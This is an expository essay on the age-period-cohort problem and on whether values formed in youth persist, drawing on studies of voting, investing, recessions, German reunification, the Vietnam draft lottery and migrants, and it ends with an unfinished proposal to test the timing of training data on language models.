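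Change can account for a small share of the variation in scores even when people move a long way. Suppose people's average scores over a long panel have a standard deviation of 10 points. From the first wave to the last, half of the people rise steadily by 10 points and half fall steadily by 10, regardless of their average score. Everyone has moved by one standard deviation, and the correlation between the first and last waves is only 0.6. Yet with many evenly spaced waves, change accounts for just 8 percent of the variation, because people are close to their own average for much of the panel.

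The length of the panel also affects how much change researchers find. When Edelmann and colleagues dropped each person's last wave, the share due to change on a given question usually fell. They infer that most differences on subjects such as abortion and civil liberties come from childhood, adolescence and early adulthood. But as they explain, the stable differences include the effects of everything that happened before the panel began, which for someone who joined after retiring includes an entire working life.

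## Testing whether experiences in youth count for more

Panels of adults begin too late to show when people acquired the values they keep. Some researchers therefore replace year of birth with a record of what happened in each year, work out how old each respondent was at the time, and estimate how much weight to give events at each age. If the impressionable years hypothesis is right, events from late adolescence and early adulthood should outweigh later ones, even among people who are now old.

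### What a measured history adds

Take the version of the invented table in which people born in 1960 score 56 percent in every survey, six points above the line through their neighbours. Suppose that schools taught the value in question, and that records show how many hours of lessons each cohort received:

| Year of birth | 1920 | 1940 | 1960 | 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of lessons | 0 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 40 |

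The 1960 cohort had 20 more hours of lessons than the average of the cohorts on either side, and six points more support. Each hour therefore adds 0.3 points. This calculation doesn't depend on the age or period slope, because the extra hours and the extra support are both departures from a straight line. The same rate applies to the other cohorts. People born in 1980 had 20 more hours than people born in 1940, so the lessons account for six points of the difference between them, which we couldn't have worked out from birth year alone.

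The method would have failed if the hours had been 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, because they would have risen in step with birth year. Any rate per hour would fit the original table, which has no bump.

The bump lets the researcher estimate the effect of the lessons, but not the whole difference between generations. If cohorts differ only in their lessons, the slopes per 20 years are −7 for age, +7 for period and +3 for cohort. If something else, such as longer schooling, also raised support by seven points from each cohort to the next, the slopes would be 0, 0 and +10, and all nine cells would stay the same. Each hour of lessons adds 0.3 points in both cases. That figure would be wrong only if some other influence also peaked with the 1960 cohort, because the researcher would then attribute its effect to the lessons.

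### American presidential voting

In *The Great Society, Reagan's Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*, Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2021) applied this idea to American elections. They pooled 319,678 survey responses from 1952 to 2016 and used Gallup's presidential approval ratings as their record of events. The method needs a record of each voter's whole life, and the ratings begin in 1937, so they dropped everyone born before then, which left 215,693 responses.

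In their raw data, Republican support among white voters rose and fell with age in a different, irregular way in each of the five elections from 2000 to 2016. When they plotted support against year of birth instead, the five curves nearly coincided, with peaks among people born around 1941 and 1968 and a dip among those born around 1952. The peaks and dip are curvature, so the identification problem does not affect them.

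To measure events, Ghitza and colleagues took the president's approval rating in each year, subtracted 50, and reversed the sign if the president was a Democrat. Eisenhower's average of 71 percent in 1960 counts as +21, and Kennedy's 88 percent in 1961 counts as −38. The model multiplies each year's figure by a weight for the voter's age in that year, then adds up the results:

generational effect = Ω × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₐxₐ)

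Here xᵢ is the figure for the year when the voter was i years old, wᵢ is the weight for that age, and a is the voter's current age. The multiplier Ω allows the importance of the whole sum to differ among white Southerners, other white voters and minorities.

The model can estimate weights for childhood even though none of the surveys interviewed children. For example, someone aged 45 in 2012 was 14 in 1981, when Reagan's approval averaged 66 percent. By comparing many cohorts, the model estimates how much the ratings at age 14 must count to match the votes people cast decades later.

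The estimated weights are close to zero in infancy, peak between the ages of about 14 and 24, and decline to zero at around 60. Events at age 18 count nearly three times as much as those later in life. The bends in the raw data help explain this result. People born in 1941 were teenagers under Eisenhower, a popular Republican, and those born in 1968 were between about 13 and 24 under Reagan and the first President Bush.

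The 1952 cohort fits less neatly, because its strongest move towards the Democrats came between 1961 and 1966, when its members were only 9 to 14. Ghitza and colleagues think the events of the Kennedy and Johnson years were powerful enough to have a lasting effect on children. Alternatively, the formative ages may differ between generations, which their model doesn't allow.

### What the voting model assumes

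The model includes a random effect for age, which is the same in every election, and a separate random effect for each election in each of the three groups, which captures the period. It also lets the period effect be stronger at the ages with the heaviest weights, but Ghitza and colleagues found no clear evidence that it was. Among Southern whites and minorities, elections most likely moved 18-year-olds and 70-year-olds equally. Among other white voters, the effect on the young was between equal and 40 percent larger. The evidence for greater openness in youth therefore comes only from the approval ratings.

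Ghitza and colleagues write that their approach resolves the age-period-cohort problem, but it does so only if approval ratings capture every lasting difference between cohorts. As with the invented lessons, the age and period effects could absorb a steady trend from another source, such as rising education or declining religion, without worsening the fit. That should leave the weights mostly unchanged, because they depend on the bends, but it might distort the estimated gap between, say, people born in 1941 and people born in 1985.

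The small number of events is a more serious problem for estimating the weights. All the voters surveyed lived through parts of the same 80 years, under 13 presidents. Surveying more people would measure the bends in voting more precisely, but it would not add presidents to compare them with. Another series, such as the state of the economy, might fit the same bends with different weights if it rose and fell at slightly different times.

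Such estimates can be fragile. In an earlier model, Larry Bartels and Simon Jackman used voting surveys to estimate both the size of each period's political shock and the weight for each age. According to Ghitza and colleagues, those weights swung between positive and negative, and almost none were distinguishable from zero. Ghitza and colleagues had far more responses and an independent measure of events, and they assumed that the weight at each age is close to the weight at the age before. That assumption doesn't determine where the peak falls, but it would make a sudden end to the formative years look gradual.

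The model explains 81 percent of the variation in voting, compared with 74 percent for a simpler model containing only period and group. Among white voters outside the South, the figures are 59 and 29 percent. But the simpler model leaves out age and birth year, so almost any description of the bends in voting across them would have fit better. The comparison shows that generations matter, but not whether approval ratings in youth are the reason.

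The results also apply mainly to white voters, as the generational effect was less than half as large among minorities. Ghitza and colleagues suggest that Black voters have been too consistently Democratic to show much of a generational pattern, and that many Hispanic and Asian immigrants spent their youth in other countries. The same three researchers used the model for a forecast in *A Generational Voting Model for Forecasting the 2020 American Presidential Election*, and the results led them to ask whether generations are still comparable in such a polarised period.

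### Investors and recent experience

In *Depression Babies* (2011), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used the same approach to study attitudes to financial risk, with a different result. They tested whether living through poor stock market returns makes people wary of shares, as many believe the Great Depression did. They used data from 1960 to 2007 from the Survey of Consumer Finances, an American survey of household wealth.

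People who had experienced low returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares, and those who did own shares put less of their money into them. These results control for age, survey year and household characteristics. In a 2009 version of the paper, Malmendier and Nagel point out that young households held few shares in the early 1980s, after a bad decade, and many in the late 1990s, after a boom. A fixed effect of being young could not explain this change.

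They measured each person's experience as a weighted average of the returns in every year since birth. The weight on a year depends on how long ago it was:

weight on the return k years ago = (age − k)^λ ÷ the sum of the same expression over all years since birth

If the exponent λ is zero, every year counts equally. A positive exponent gives more weight to recent years, and a negative one gives more weight to early years. If the exponent is 1, a 50-year-old's experience from 10 years ago has a weight proportional to 50 − 10 = 40, and one from 30 years ago has a weight proportional to 50 − 30 = 20, so the recent experience counts twice as much.

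Malmendier and Nagel estimated the exponent from the data and found that recent returns matter more. They also found that early experiences still had a significant influence several decades later. Malmendier, Pouzo and Vanasco (2020) make the same point against theories in which investors look back only a year or two. With an exponent of 1, the influence of early experience declines slowly:

| Current age | Weight on an event at age 20 | Weight on last year's event |
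|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| 70 | 0.8% | 2.9% |

Malmendier and Nagel found that recent returns affect the young most, and the right-hand column shows why. Young people have fewer years to average over, so each new one changes the average more. Even if every year counted equally, last year's event would have a weight of 3.4 percent at age 30 and 1.4 percent at age 70. A strong reaction among the young therefore does not by itself show that youth is a special formative period.

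### Whether the two findings conflict

In Malmendier and Nagel's formula, age − k is the person's age when an event happened. Their result therefore implies that a 50-year-old gives more weight to what happened at 40 than at 20. Ghitza and colleagues found the opposite for voting.

Both findings could be right, because the studies measure different things. Investors have a practical reason to focus on recent returns, which might help them predict the next few years. Party loyalty is closer to an identity, and people may keep it without reassessing it every year. Evidence that financial caution responds to recent events is no reason to expect moral or political values to respond the same way.

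The two models also deal differently with the link between age at exposure and time since exposure. These add up to a person's current age, so among people of the same age, "recent events count more" and "events in youth count less" are the same statement. Researchers can separate them only by comparing people of different ages, and each model restricts what such a comparison can show. The voting model assumes that an event at 18 contributes as much at 70 as it did at 25, so it rules out fading. In the investor model, the weights within a person's life can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay equal, so the model cannot show a peak at 18 even if there is one.

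If impressions of events fade, the voting model should overestimate the weights for later ages compared with those for youth. An event someone experienced at 60 is still fairly recent when they answer a survey, whereas an event experienced at 18 is long past for most respondents. Fading is therefore an unlikely explanation for the peak at 14 to 24, but it might help explain why childhood events seem to count for so little, since those are the oldest of all.

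A model could let an experience's weight depend on both age at exposure and time since exposure. Estimating so many more weights from the same few decades of history would require data on people who lived through different events at the same time.

### Recessions in early adulthood

Researchers can use regional differences to compare people of the same age and birth year who had different experiences in youth. Two Americans born in 1960 and interviewed in 2000 are the same age, so age, birth year and survey year cannot explain why their views differ. If one lived through a regional recession between 1978 and 1985, when both were aged 18 to 25, and the other did not, the recession might explain the difference.

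The regions may also differ in lasting ways, so a researcher needs a second comparison. Suppose 55 percent of people born in 1960 support redistribution in the region that had the recession and 50 percent in the other. Among people born in 1945, the figures are 52 and 50. The gap is three points wider in the later cohort. Comparing the two gaps cancels out any permanent difference between the regions, so the three points are an estimate of how much more a recession matters at 18 to 25 than at 33 to 40.

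Both cohorts experienced the recession equally long ago, so its influence fading at the same rate in both cannot explain the three points. But the cohorts are 40 and 55 when interviewed, and the recession may have affected both equally at first, then worn off faster in the older one. The comparison would also mislead if something else happened to young people in one region during those years, or if people whose views had changed moved away.

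Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2014), in *Growing up in a Recession*, used this kind of regional variation in the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2010. They also used a study of Americans who finished high school in 1972 and surveys from 37 countries. They reported that people who had experienced a recession when young were more likely to believe that success depends on luck, to favour redistribution and to vote for left-wing parties. They also reported that the effect on beliefs was long-lasting.

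The Review of Economic Studies retracted the article in January 2023. According to the notice, *Retraction of: Growing up in a Recession*, nobody can replicate the original findings, probably because of an accidental coding error. The original code and data no longer exist, and a new analysis of very similar data did not support the results.

In *Revisiting the effect of growing up in a recession*, published the same year, Bietenbeck and Thiemann (2023) reported more favourable results. They reanalysed the General Social Survey and the international surveys and reproduced the results for questions that directly measure support for redistribution, but the results for other outcomes were less clear. Adding newer surveys made little difference, and a separate international survey also supported the original finding. FORRT's replication database lists the study as a successful replication, based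 on its abstract.

The notice does not specify which results failed, so it may not contradict Bietenbeck and Thiemann on redistribution. It is sensible to give the retracted article no weight and to treat their reanalysis as moderate evidence for that one attitude. The claims about luck and voting have much weaker support.

Later research makes the political direction of the effect even less certain. Giuliano and Spilimbergo's (2025) review, *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs*, concludes that economic shocks generally push people to the right, whereas their retracted article had found a move to the left. The review also concludes that experiences in young adulthood have stronger and more lasting effects. Bietenbeck, Sunde and Thiemann (2025), in *Recession experiences during early adulthood shape prosocial attitudes later in life*, studied about 64,000 people in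 74 countries and found that those who had lived through a recession in early adulthood showed less concern for others. This finding is compatible with the one on redistribution, because someone could become less generous and still want the state to redistribute income, perhaps as insurance against hard times.

### Cohort effects as uneven effects of events

All these studies need a measured event, but the model Luo and Hodges (2019) propose in *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* does not. They start from Ryder's argument that social change creates distinct cohorts only if it affects people of different ages differently. They therefore define a cohort effect as an interaction between age and period, meaning how much the effect of the year depends on a person's age.

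The model first estimates a separate effect for each age group and each year. The residual in each cell of the table is what these effects leave unexplained, and each cohort's residuals lie along a diagonal. Their average shows how far the cohort stands out, and their trend shows whether it stands out more or less as it ages.

In the invented table with the bump, the leftovers are +4 in every cell of the 1960 cohort and −2 in every other cell, so the model correctly places that cohort six points above the rest. The model also works for the earlier example of an event in 1990 that affected only people aged about 30. In that example, the 1960 cohort's leftovers are 1.3, 3.3 and 3.3, which shows that the cohort changed after its first survey.

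Luo and Hodges tested the model on American women's employment between 1990 and 2017, using more than a million records. White women born between about 1950 and 1960 were more likely to work or look for work than their ages and the survey years would suggest, and this difference grew as they got older. Those born between about 1965 and 1980 were less likely to do so, and this difference also grew with age. Far fewer cohorts of Black women differed from what their ages and the survey years would suggest.

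The main objection is that the model measures something different from what most researchers want to know. In the original invented table, age and year effects alone reproduce the steady rise from one cohort to the next, so the leftovers, and therefore the estimated cohort effects, are all zero.

Luo and Hodges say they do not intend to recover the cohort effects of the older model. They argue that sociologists never had in mind a cohort effect independent of age and period. This is a fair criticism of the older model, but it does not answer the objection. Suppose that in each generation, new events permanently raise support among the young by another ten points and leave everyone else unchanged. This is the process Ryder described, in which events affect one age group and not the others. Yet it produces the original table, in which Luo and Hodges's model finds nothing because the trend is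 steady.

When the model does find an interaction, it isn't necessarily a cohort effect. Luo and Hodges acknowledge that treating age or period as the interaction would fit the data equally well. For example, in the Finnish voting records in Nemčok and Wass (2021), in *Generations and Political Engagement*, turnout fell from 74.1 to 59.5 percent among 31-year-olds between the elections of 1987 and 1999, but only from 87.2 to 80.8 percent among 62-year-olds. The later group of 31-year-olds may have been a less politically engaged generation, or people in general may have started voting at a later age.

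In 2019, when members of the same cohort were 51, their turnout was 75.0 percent, compared with 84.9 percent among 51-year-olds in 1987. The 2019 figures cover only about 30 percent of Finnish voters, in districts with electronic registers. The cohort had made up about a third of its original shortfall of 14.6 points, but the remaining gap of 9.9 points was larger than the fall in national turnout since 1987, which was only about four points. Part of the difference had therefore lasted for 20 years, although the records cannot show whether it began with something these voters learned when they were young.

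## Using borders, reforms and migration as comparisons

The studies of regional recessions in the previous section compared people of the same age, birth year and survey year who differed in one early experience. Borders, school reforms, draft lotteries and migration offer similar comparisons.

The identification problem does not affect such a comparison. Each point on the line of solutions splits the answers differently between age, period and cohort, but the split is the same for both groups, so the gap between them does not change. The researcher instead has to defend the assumption that the two groups would have given the same answers without the experience.

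### East and West Germans after reunification

From 1945 to 1990 East Germans lived under communism, while West Germans lived in a market economy. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, treated the division as an experiment on attitudes to the state. They used answers that people in a large German panel gave in 1997 and 2002 about who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families, and people who need care. They counted anyone who had lived in the East before reunification as East German, wherever that person lived later.

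*Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) repeated the analysis and added answers from 2017, for a total of about 24,800 people. In 1997, East Germans were 14.8 to 17.8 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to say that security was only or mostly the state's job. That gap narrowed by 3.6 to 6.5 points over the next five years, and the original study concluded that it would close within 20 to 40 years.

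Convergence then slowed. Between 2002 and 2017 the gap narrowed significantly only for support of the unemployed. The gap in support for the sick fell by 1.5 points over those 15 years, to 9.8 points. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln calculate that it would take another 98 years to close at that pace, but this is a weak forecast because a fall of 1.5 points is too small to distinguish from no change.

Among all respondents in the panel, the East-West gap on unemployment narrowed by 6.8 points between 2002 and 2017. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, it narrowed by only 0.5 points, so most of the later convergence came from younger people replacing older ones. The gap persisted in this group even though its members' views changed. On most of the five questions, both East and West Germans in the group moved after 1997 towards favouring a larger role for the state.

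### Whether communism caused the gap

East and West Germans already differed when the division began. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that many social and economic statistics already differed across the future border before the Second World War. In the election of December 1924, according to a German-language summary by Becker and colleagues, the Communist Party's share of the vote was twice as high in the East as in the West, and the share of all left-wing parties was 15 percentage points higher. Protestants in the East also went to church less. A fifth of the East's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were not a random sample of the population.

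Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that this criticism does not apply to their design, because the gap is widest among older people, who lived longest under the two systems, and because individuals converged after 1990.

Neither the age pattern nor the convergence after 1990 settles what caused the gap between East and West Germans. A regional difference that stayed the same from one generation to the next would produce an equal gap at every age, but a pre-war difference that was fading would be largest among the oldest people, who grew up closest to it. If people who disliked state control were more likely to move from East to West, their flight would also widen the gap most among the old, who were old enough to choose to leave before 1961. The convergence shows that people's views responded to something after 1990, but not what had separated them before.

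The gap may also reflect conditions after reunification. The survey first asked these questions seven years later, after East Germans had been through rapid privatisation and a steep rise in unemployment. When Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln allowed for the unemployment rate in each federal state, the estimated difference in 1997 shrank by 23 to 33 percent. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary of the original study, attributes about a third of the difference to the East having become poorer and now gaining from redistribution. Communism may have caused that poverty, but if people want state support because they are poor today, that does not show that an early value has lasted.

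Young Germans who never lived under communism provide another test. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln examined about 870 people born between 1990 and 1999. Those with at least one East German parent favoured the state more on all five questions, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. Being born in the East made no detectable difference once the researchers allowed for parentage. That result is weak because so few people have Eastern parents and a Western birthplace, or the reverse, that the estimates are imprecise.

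Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln conclude that parents pass their preferences on, which would make a political system's effects very persistent. The finding also supports their critics, because if East German parents could pass on a liking for state support to children who never experienced communism, left-wing parents of the 1920s could have passed one on to children who grew up under it.

### The case of working mothers

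Kleinschrot (2023), in *Gender Norms under Socialism and Capitalism*, analysed a rare pre-reunification survey of attitudes to working mothers, conducted by an East German institute in 1984. The state expected mothers to work full time and provided nurseries for that purpose, but a third of respondents rejected this official view. The true share may have been higher, since the state controlled the institute.

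Kleinschrot also reports figures from 2016 on whether a mother who works full time can have as meaningful a relationship with her toddler as one who does not work. About 90 percent of East German women born between 1950 and the mid-1970s said she could, compared with 63 percent of their West German counterparts. Among those born after 1975, the figures were 79 and 58 percent. The gap fell only from 27 points to 21, even though the oldest East Germans in the later group were about 14 at reunification and many had no memory of communism. Their own early experience of it can hardly explain most of the remaining gap, so parents or present-day conditions probably matter more.

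Gundula Zoch's panel study, as summarised by the Leibniz Institute for Educational Trajectories, supports present-day conditions as an explanation for East-West differences in views of gender roles. She followed people born in the early 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, using annual surveys that began in 2008, and traced much of the gap to differences in part-time work, religion and immigrant background. The gap narrowed visibly in under ten years, mainly because West Germans changed their views while the state was expanding childcare. However, adjusting for religion may hide part of communism's effect, because communism may have made people less religious, and less religious people may accept working mothers more readily.

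### Years under communism, or years of youth

If communism did cause the gap between East and West Germans in attitudes to the state, the impressionable years hypothesis predicts that the gap should be clearly wider for people born in 1965 than for people born in 1980. East Germans born in 1965 spent all of childhood and early adulthood under communism, while those born in 1980 were only ten when it ended and went through late adolescence in the reunited country.

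Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln did not find this. Their estimated East-West gap was about the same for people born between 1961 and 1975 as for those born later. It was moderately wider for people born between 1946 and 1960, and two to four times as wide for those born before 1946, many of whom were already teenagers or adults when communism arrived. The obvious reading is that several decades of adult life under a system matter at least as much as growing up under it.

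This reading has the same weaknesses as the rest of the German evidence, since pre-war differences and selective flight would also widen the gap between the oldest East and West Germans. But it shows how easily a lasting difference can look like evidence of early learning. East Germans still differed from West Germans 27 years after reunification, yet those who had lived under communism only as children differed much less than those who had lived under it mostly as adults.

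### China's new textbooks

School reforms give more precise control over what people learned and when. Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government introduced a new senior high school curriculum in one group of provinces after another. Davide Cantoni and colleagues, in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), used the staggered dates to study the curriculum's effect on political attitudes.

The researchers surveyed about 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. They compared students who had started senior high school in the same year in provinces with and without the new textbooks. As in the recession example, they used other cohorts from the same provinces to remove lasting regional differences. Government documents described the views that the reform was meant to encourage, so the researchers could check the answers against those views rather than look for any difference.

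The reform often changed students' views as intended. Those who had used the new textbooks viewed China's system of government more favourably, were more sceptical of free markets, and had different ideas of what democracy means. The evidence on whether their behaviour changed was mixed.

The design deals well with differences between provinces, unless something else changed in the same provinces in the same years. A greater worry is that students may have learned what to answer from the new textbooks without changing what they believed. Peking University is also among the most selective in the country, and its students may absorb textbooks unusually well. The main limitation for the question of persistence is that the students had left school just a few years earlier, so the study shows only that schools can shape attitudes and that the effect lasts for part of a degree course. Researchers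 could still learn whether it lasts longer, because even when the students are 50, their province and school year will identify which textbooks they used.

### The Vietnam draft lottery

In December 1969 the United States government drew birth dates to decide the order in which it would draft young men for the Vietnam War. Men whose dates received a number up to 195 could expect to be called up, and the rest were safe. The lottery therefore randomly split men of the same age and country into two groups with very different prospects.

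*Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) followed these men using the panel of American high school students described in an earlier section, which included data on their politics from before and after the lottery. They were about 22 when the lottery took place. By 1973, those with low numbers were more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than those with safe numbers. They were also more likely to have abandoned the party they had supported as teenagers. The lottery number had a larger effect on their views than their teenage party loyalty did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that political values are fixed before adulthood.

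Men with low draft lottery numbers still viewed the Vietnam War more negatively in 1997, and men who had switched party tended to stay with the new one. But the differences in ideology faded, and the large differences in voting seen in 1972 had disappeared by 1980. Press reports emphasised the lasting effects. The New Republic's *The Lottery That Made Some Boomer Men Liberal* described the shift towards the Democrats as permanent, and Pacific Standard's *For Some Boomers, Political Affiliation A Matter of Chance* quoted Erikson and Stoker's remark that the effects lasted, for some men, "evidently a lifetime".

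The study included only 260 men. If half of them had low draft numbers, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 0.12 standard deviations, so the study could easily miss a lasting effect of 0.2. But larger studies have not found one. Green, Davenport and Hanson (2018), in *Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes*, surveyed men from the draft generation between 2014 and 2016 and found no appreciable effect on a wide range of attitudes. In a very large database of registered voters, men with low numbers were as likely as men with high numbers to vote and to register with each party.

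According to *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Draft Lottery Numbers* (2017), the 1969 draft lottery was not properly random, because a man's chance of getting a low number depended partly on the time of year he was born. This would matter only if men born in different seasons had different politics, and there is little sign that they do.

### Military service and racial attitudes

Green and Hyman-Metzger (2024), in *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites’ Racial Attitudes*, asked whether serving alongside Black soldiers changed white men's views. They persuaded the organisation that runs the General Social Survey to match respondents' birth dates to lottery results, then analysed 20 race-related measures from surveys between 1978 and 2021.

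Men born from 1950 to 1952 were the only ones whose chance of serving depended much on the lottery. Most older men had already enlisted or obtained a deferment, and the government called up nobody born in 1953. Green and Hyman-Metzger used these groups to check whether a low number changed racial attitudes even when it did not lead to military service. They also looked at women whose birth dates had come up in the lottery, although the draft did not apply to them.

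| Group | Effect of a low number on the chance of serving | Effect on racial attitudes, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| White men born 1950–52 | +17.1 points | +0.071 |
| White men born 1944–49 | +2.4 points | Slightly below zero |
| White men born 1953 | +3.2 points | −0.013 |
| Women | Not eligible | +0.042 |

White men born in 1950–52 with low draft lottery numbers had more favourable attitudes to Black people and to policies meant to help them than those with high numbers. The lottery determined whether about one in six of these men served. If service caused the difference in attitudes, its effect on those men must have been about six times as large as that difference, or 0.43 standard deviations.

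The table also explains why Erikson and Stoker found that military service did not account for their results. The men in their panel were born around 1947, and for men of that age the lottery hardly affected who served. Their politics probably changed because of the threat of the draft.

The racial result is tentative. The women's figure should be zero, but it is more than half as large as the men's, which gives an idea of how large a figure chance alone can produce. Green and Hyman-Metzger acknowledge that the result does not pass the stricter test required because the study planned to examine 28 outcomes.

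If the effect is real, it weakened over time. In their model, it was 0.18 standard deviations in 1978 and shrank by 0.0055 a year, which would bring it to zero around 2010. They interpret this as support for the lifelong openness view, in which new experiences gradually replace old ones.

A gap can close without anyone losing what they learned. Suppose 60 percent of drafted men and 50 percent of undrafted men approved of interracial marriage in 1978, and 90 percent of both groups approved by 2018. The effect of the draft would have disappeared because the undrafted men caught up, even though the drafted men kept their tolerance. White Americans became much more accepting of interracial marriage over those decades. A study has to report the level of support in each group as well as the difference between them to distinguish forgetting from catching up.

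### Migrants and the age at arrival

Migrants seem to offer a comparison that the other cases lack, because they enter a new society at every age from infancy to retirement. If early experience shapes values more than later experience does, people who arrived as children should take on more of the new country's values than people who arrived as adults.

Suppose two 40-year-old women migrated to the same country, one at age 10 and the other at 30, and score 70 and 50 on a measure of attachment to it. The first arrived younger, but she has also lived there for 30 years, compared with 10 for the second. The 20-point gap would result if attachment grew by one point for each year of residence, whatever the age at arrival. It would also result if years of residence made no difference and each year of delay before arriving lowered attachment by one point.

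It is tempting to add a third woman who arrived at 30 and has also lived there for 30 years. She matches the first in residence and the second in age at arrival. If she scores 70, residence appears to be what counts. But she is 60, and her score could be higher because of her age. Current age equals age at arrival plus years of residence, so this is another equation of the kind that links time since exposure to age at testing. These two sets of slopes fit all three women:

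| Explanation | Per year of age at arrival | Per year of residence | Per year of current age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residence matters | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Arriving young matters, and so does getting older | −1 | 0 | +1 |

People born in the new country could help, since their scores would show how attachment changes with age among those who never moved. If their attachment does not change with age, and ageing affects migrants and natives alike, the second explanation is wrong.

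Cheung, Chudek and Heine studied 232 immigrants from Hong Kong in Vancouver, in *Evidence for a Sensitive Period for Acculturation* (2011). They compared how much early and late arrivals' attachment increased with each year of residence, rather than how attached the two groups were, which avoids part of this difficulty. People with more years in Canada identified more strongly with Canadian culture if they had arrived young, but not if they had arrived later. Identification with Chinese culture was unrelated to age at arrival or length of residence. Cheung and colleagues concluded that there is a sensitive period for taking on a new culture.

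This is better evidence than a simple gap between early and late arrivals, because slopes in arrival age, residence and current age cannot create a difference in rates. A curve in current age can. Imagine that attachment to Canada depends only on how old people are now, rising until 45, when work and children bring them into most contact with other Canadians, and falling afterwards:

| Age at arrival | Score after 10 years | Score after 20 years |
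|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.5 (aged 20) | 55.5 (aged 30) |
| 45 | 58 (aged 55) | 52 (aged 65) |

In these invented figures, the early arrivals become more attached over time and the late arrivals less so, although age at arrival has no effect. Researchers can test this explanation because it implies that any two migrants who are now the same age will have the same score.

The Vancouver study also surveyed each person only once, so the migrants with 20 years of residence were different people from those with five. They had left Hong Kong in different circumstances, some long before Britain handed the territory to China in 1997. Migrants who never felt at home in Canada may have gone back, leaving the more attached ones to answer the survey. If young arrivals were more likely to leave for that reason, those who stayed would appear to have grown steadily more Canadian. Following the same migrants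 from arrival would remove these problems, but current age would still equal age at arrival plus years of residence.

*How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?*, a panel study of immigrants in Germany, used the same five questions as the research on reunification. In 1997, Turkish immigrants in West Germany favoured state support for the sick, the old and families more than West Germans did, but not for the unemployed. This difference is consistent with immigrants bringing values from their country of origin. It does not show whether those who left at 10 kept fewer of these values than those who left at 30, or whether immigrants' current circumstances make state support more attractive to them.

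### Lasting effects and the advantage of coming early

People who say that early values last usually make two separate claims. One is that an experience still makes a difference years later. The other is that the same experience, in the same dose and measured after the same interval, would have made less difference had it come later in life. Studies of borders, reforms and migration mostly provide evidence about the first claim.

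The draft lottery and the Chinese reform cannot test the second claim, because everyone had the experience at nearly the same age. Erikson and Stoker showed that the threat of being drafted at 22 changed men's opinion of the war for 28 years. Nobody knows whether the same threat would have changed 45-year-olds' opinions for as long, because the government did not draft them. In Germany and Vancouver, people encountered the new system at different ages, but those who encountered it younger usually also had a different amount of exposure to it.

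Testing the second claim requires groups who have the same experience, for the same length of time, at different ages. Chance should decide who has it and when, or at least something unrelated to their values. Each group needs a comparison group of the same age without the experience, so that researchers can subtract whatever age does to the attitude by itself. They also need to measure the effect twice, once soon afterwards and again after an equal interval. Suppose a course on free speech has one of these effects, in percentage points:

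| Age at the course | After 1 year | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 6 |
| 35, if adults learn less | 4 | 3 |
| 35, if adults forget more | 8 | 3 |

A researcher with only the 20-year results would see 6 points against 3 in either case and might conclude that values learned early last longer. In the second row, though, the adults gained less than the teenagers but kept the same share of their gain, three-quarters. Only the third row supports the researcher's conclusion.

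Even this design cannot show whether the course's effect is easier to detect at one age than at another. After 20 years the first group is 35 and the second is 55, and the comparison groups show only how people of those ages differ without the course.

Germany comes close to meeting one of these requirements. East Germans born in 1920 and in 1940 both lived under communism for 45 years, until 1990, but the older group was 25 when it began and the younger group was 5. If early experience counts for more, the East-West gap should be wider among those born in 1940. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln's published table cannot be used to test this because it puts everyone born before 1946 into one group. A finer breakdown could be, although those born in 1920 were already 77 at the first survey, and voters in the regions where they grew up were already divided between East and West in 1924.

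## Designing a training run that separates timing, amount and elapsed time

Researchers studying borders, lotteries and migration could not randomly assign the same experience to people of different ages and then measure its effect after the same interval. Researchers can do this with language models. They can make copies of a partly trained model, train each copy on the same text at a different point in its training, and compare them with a copy that was not trained on that text.

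A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. In each training step, the model makes predictions for a batch of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct words more likely. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a particular step. A random seed is a number that fixes the random parts of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the text.

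Developers train a model in stages, starting with pretraining, which takes most of the steps and uses huge amounts of general text. Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage on more carefully chosen text. Post-training teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions, and developers often use it to try to shape the model's values as well. A model's "value" here means only a consistent tendency in its answers, such as siding with free speech across many questions.

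### How far the human terms carry over

| Studies of people | Training a model | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Steps completed | Models have no biological ageing, but their learning rate usually falls on a schedule |
| Period | The data served at a given step | Runs share no calendar, so a researcher can serve the same text at any step |
| Cohort | The early data of a run | A researcher can choose the early data and change nothing else |

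Nobody can change a person's year of birth without also changing their age or the current year, but a researcher can easily make the equivalent change in training. They can give two models different early text, train both for 50,000 steps, then give both the same batch. Early data, steps completed and current data can all vary independently, so the equation linking age, period and cohort no longer applies.

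Models also help because they don't age biologically. Children may learn languages easily because their brains are still maturing, or because early learning makes later learning harder. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) suggests using models to distinguish these explanations, since researchers can control when a model encounters a language. But most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end. This reintroduces a kind of maturation that researchers may overlook, because it makes the model less changeable whatever it has learned.

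### The equation that remains

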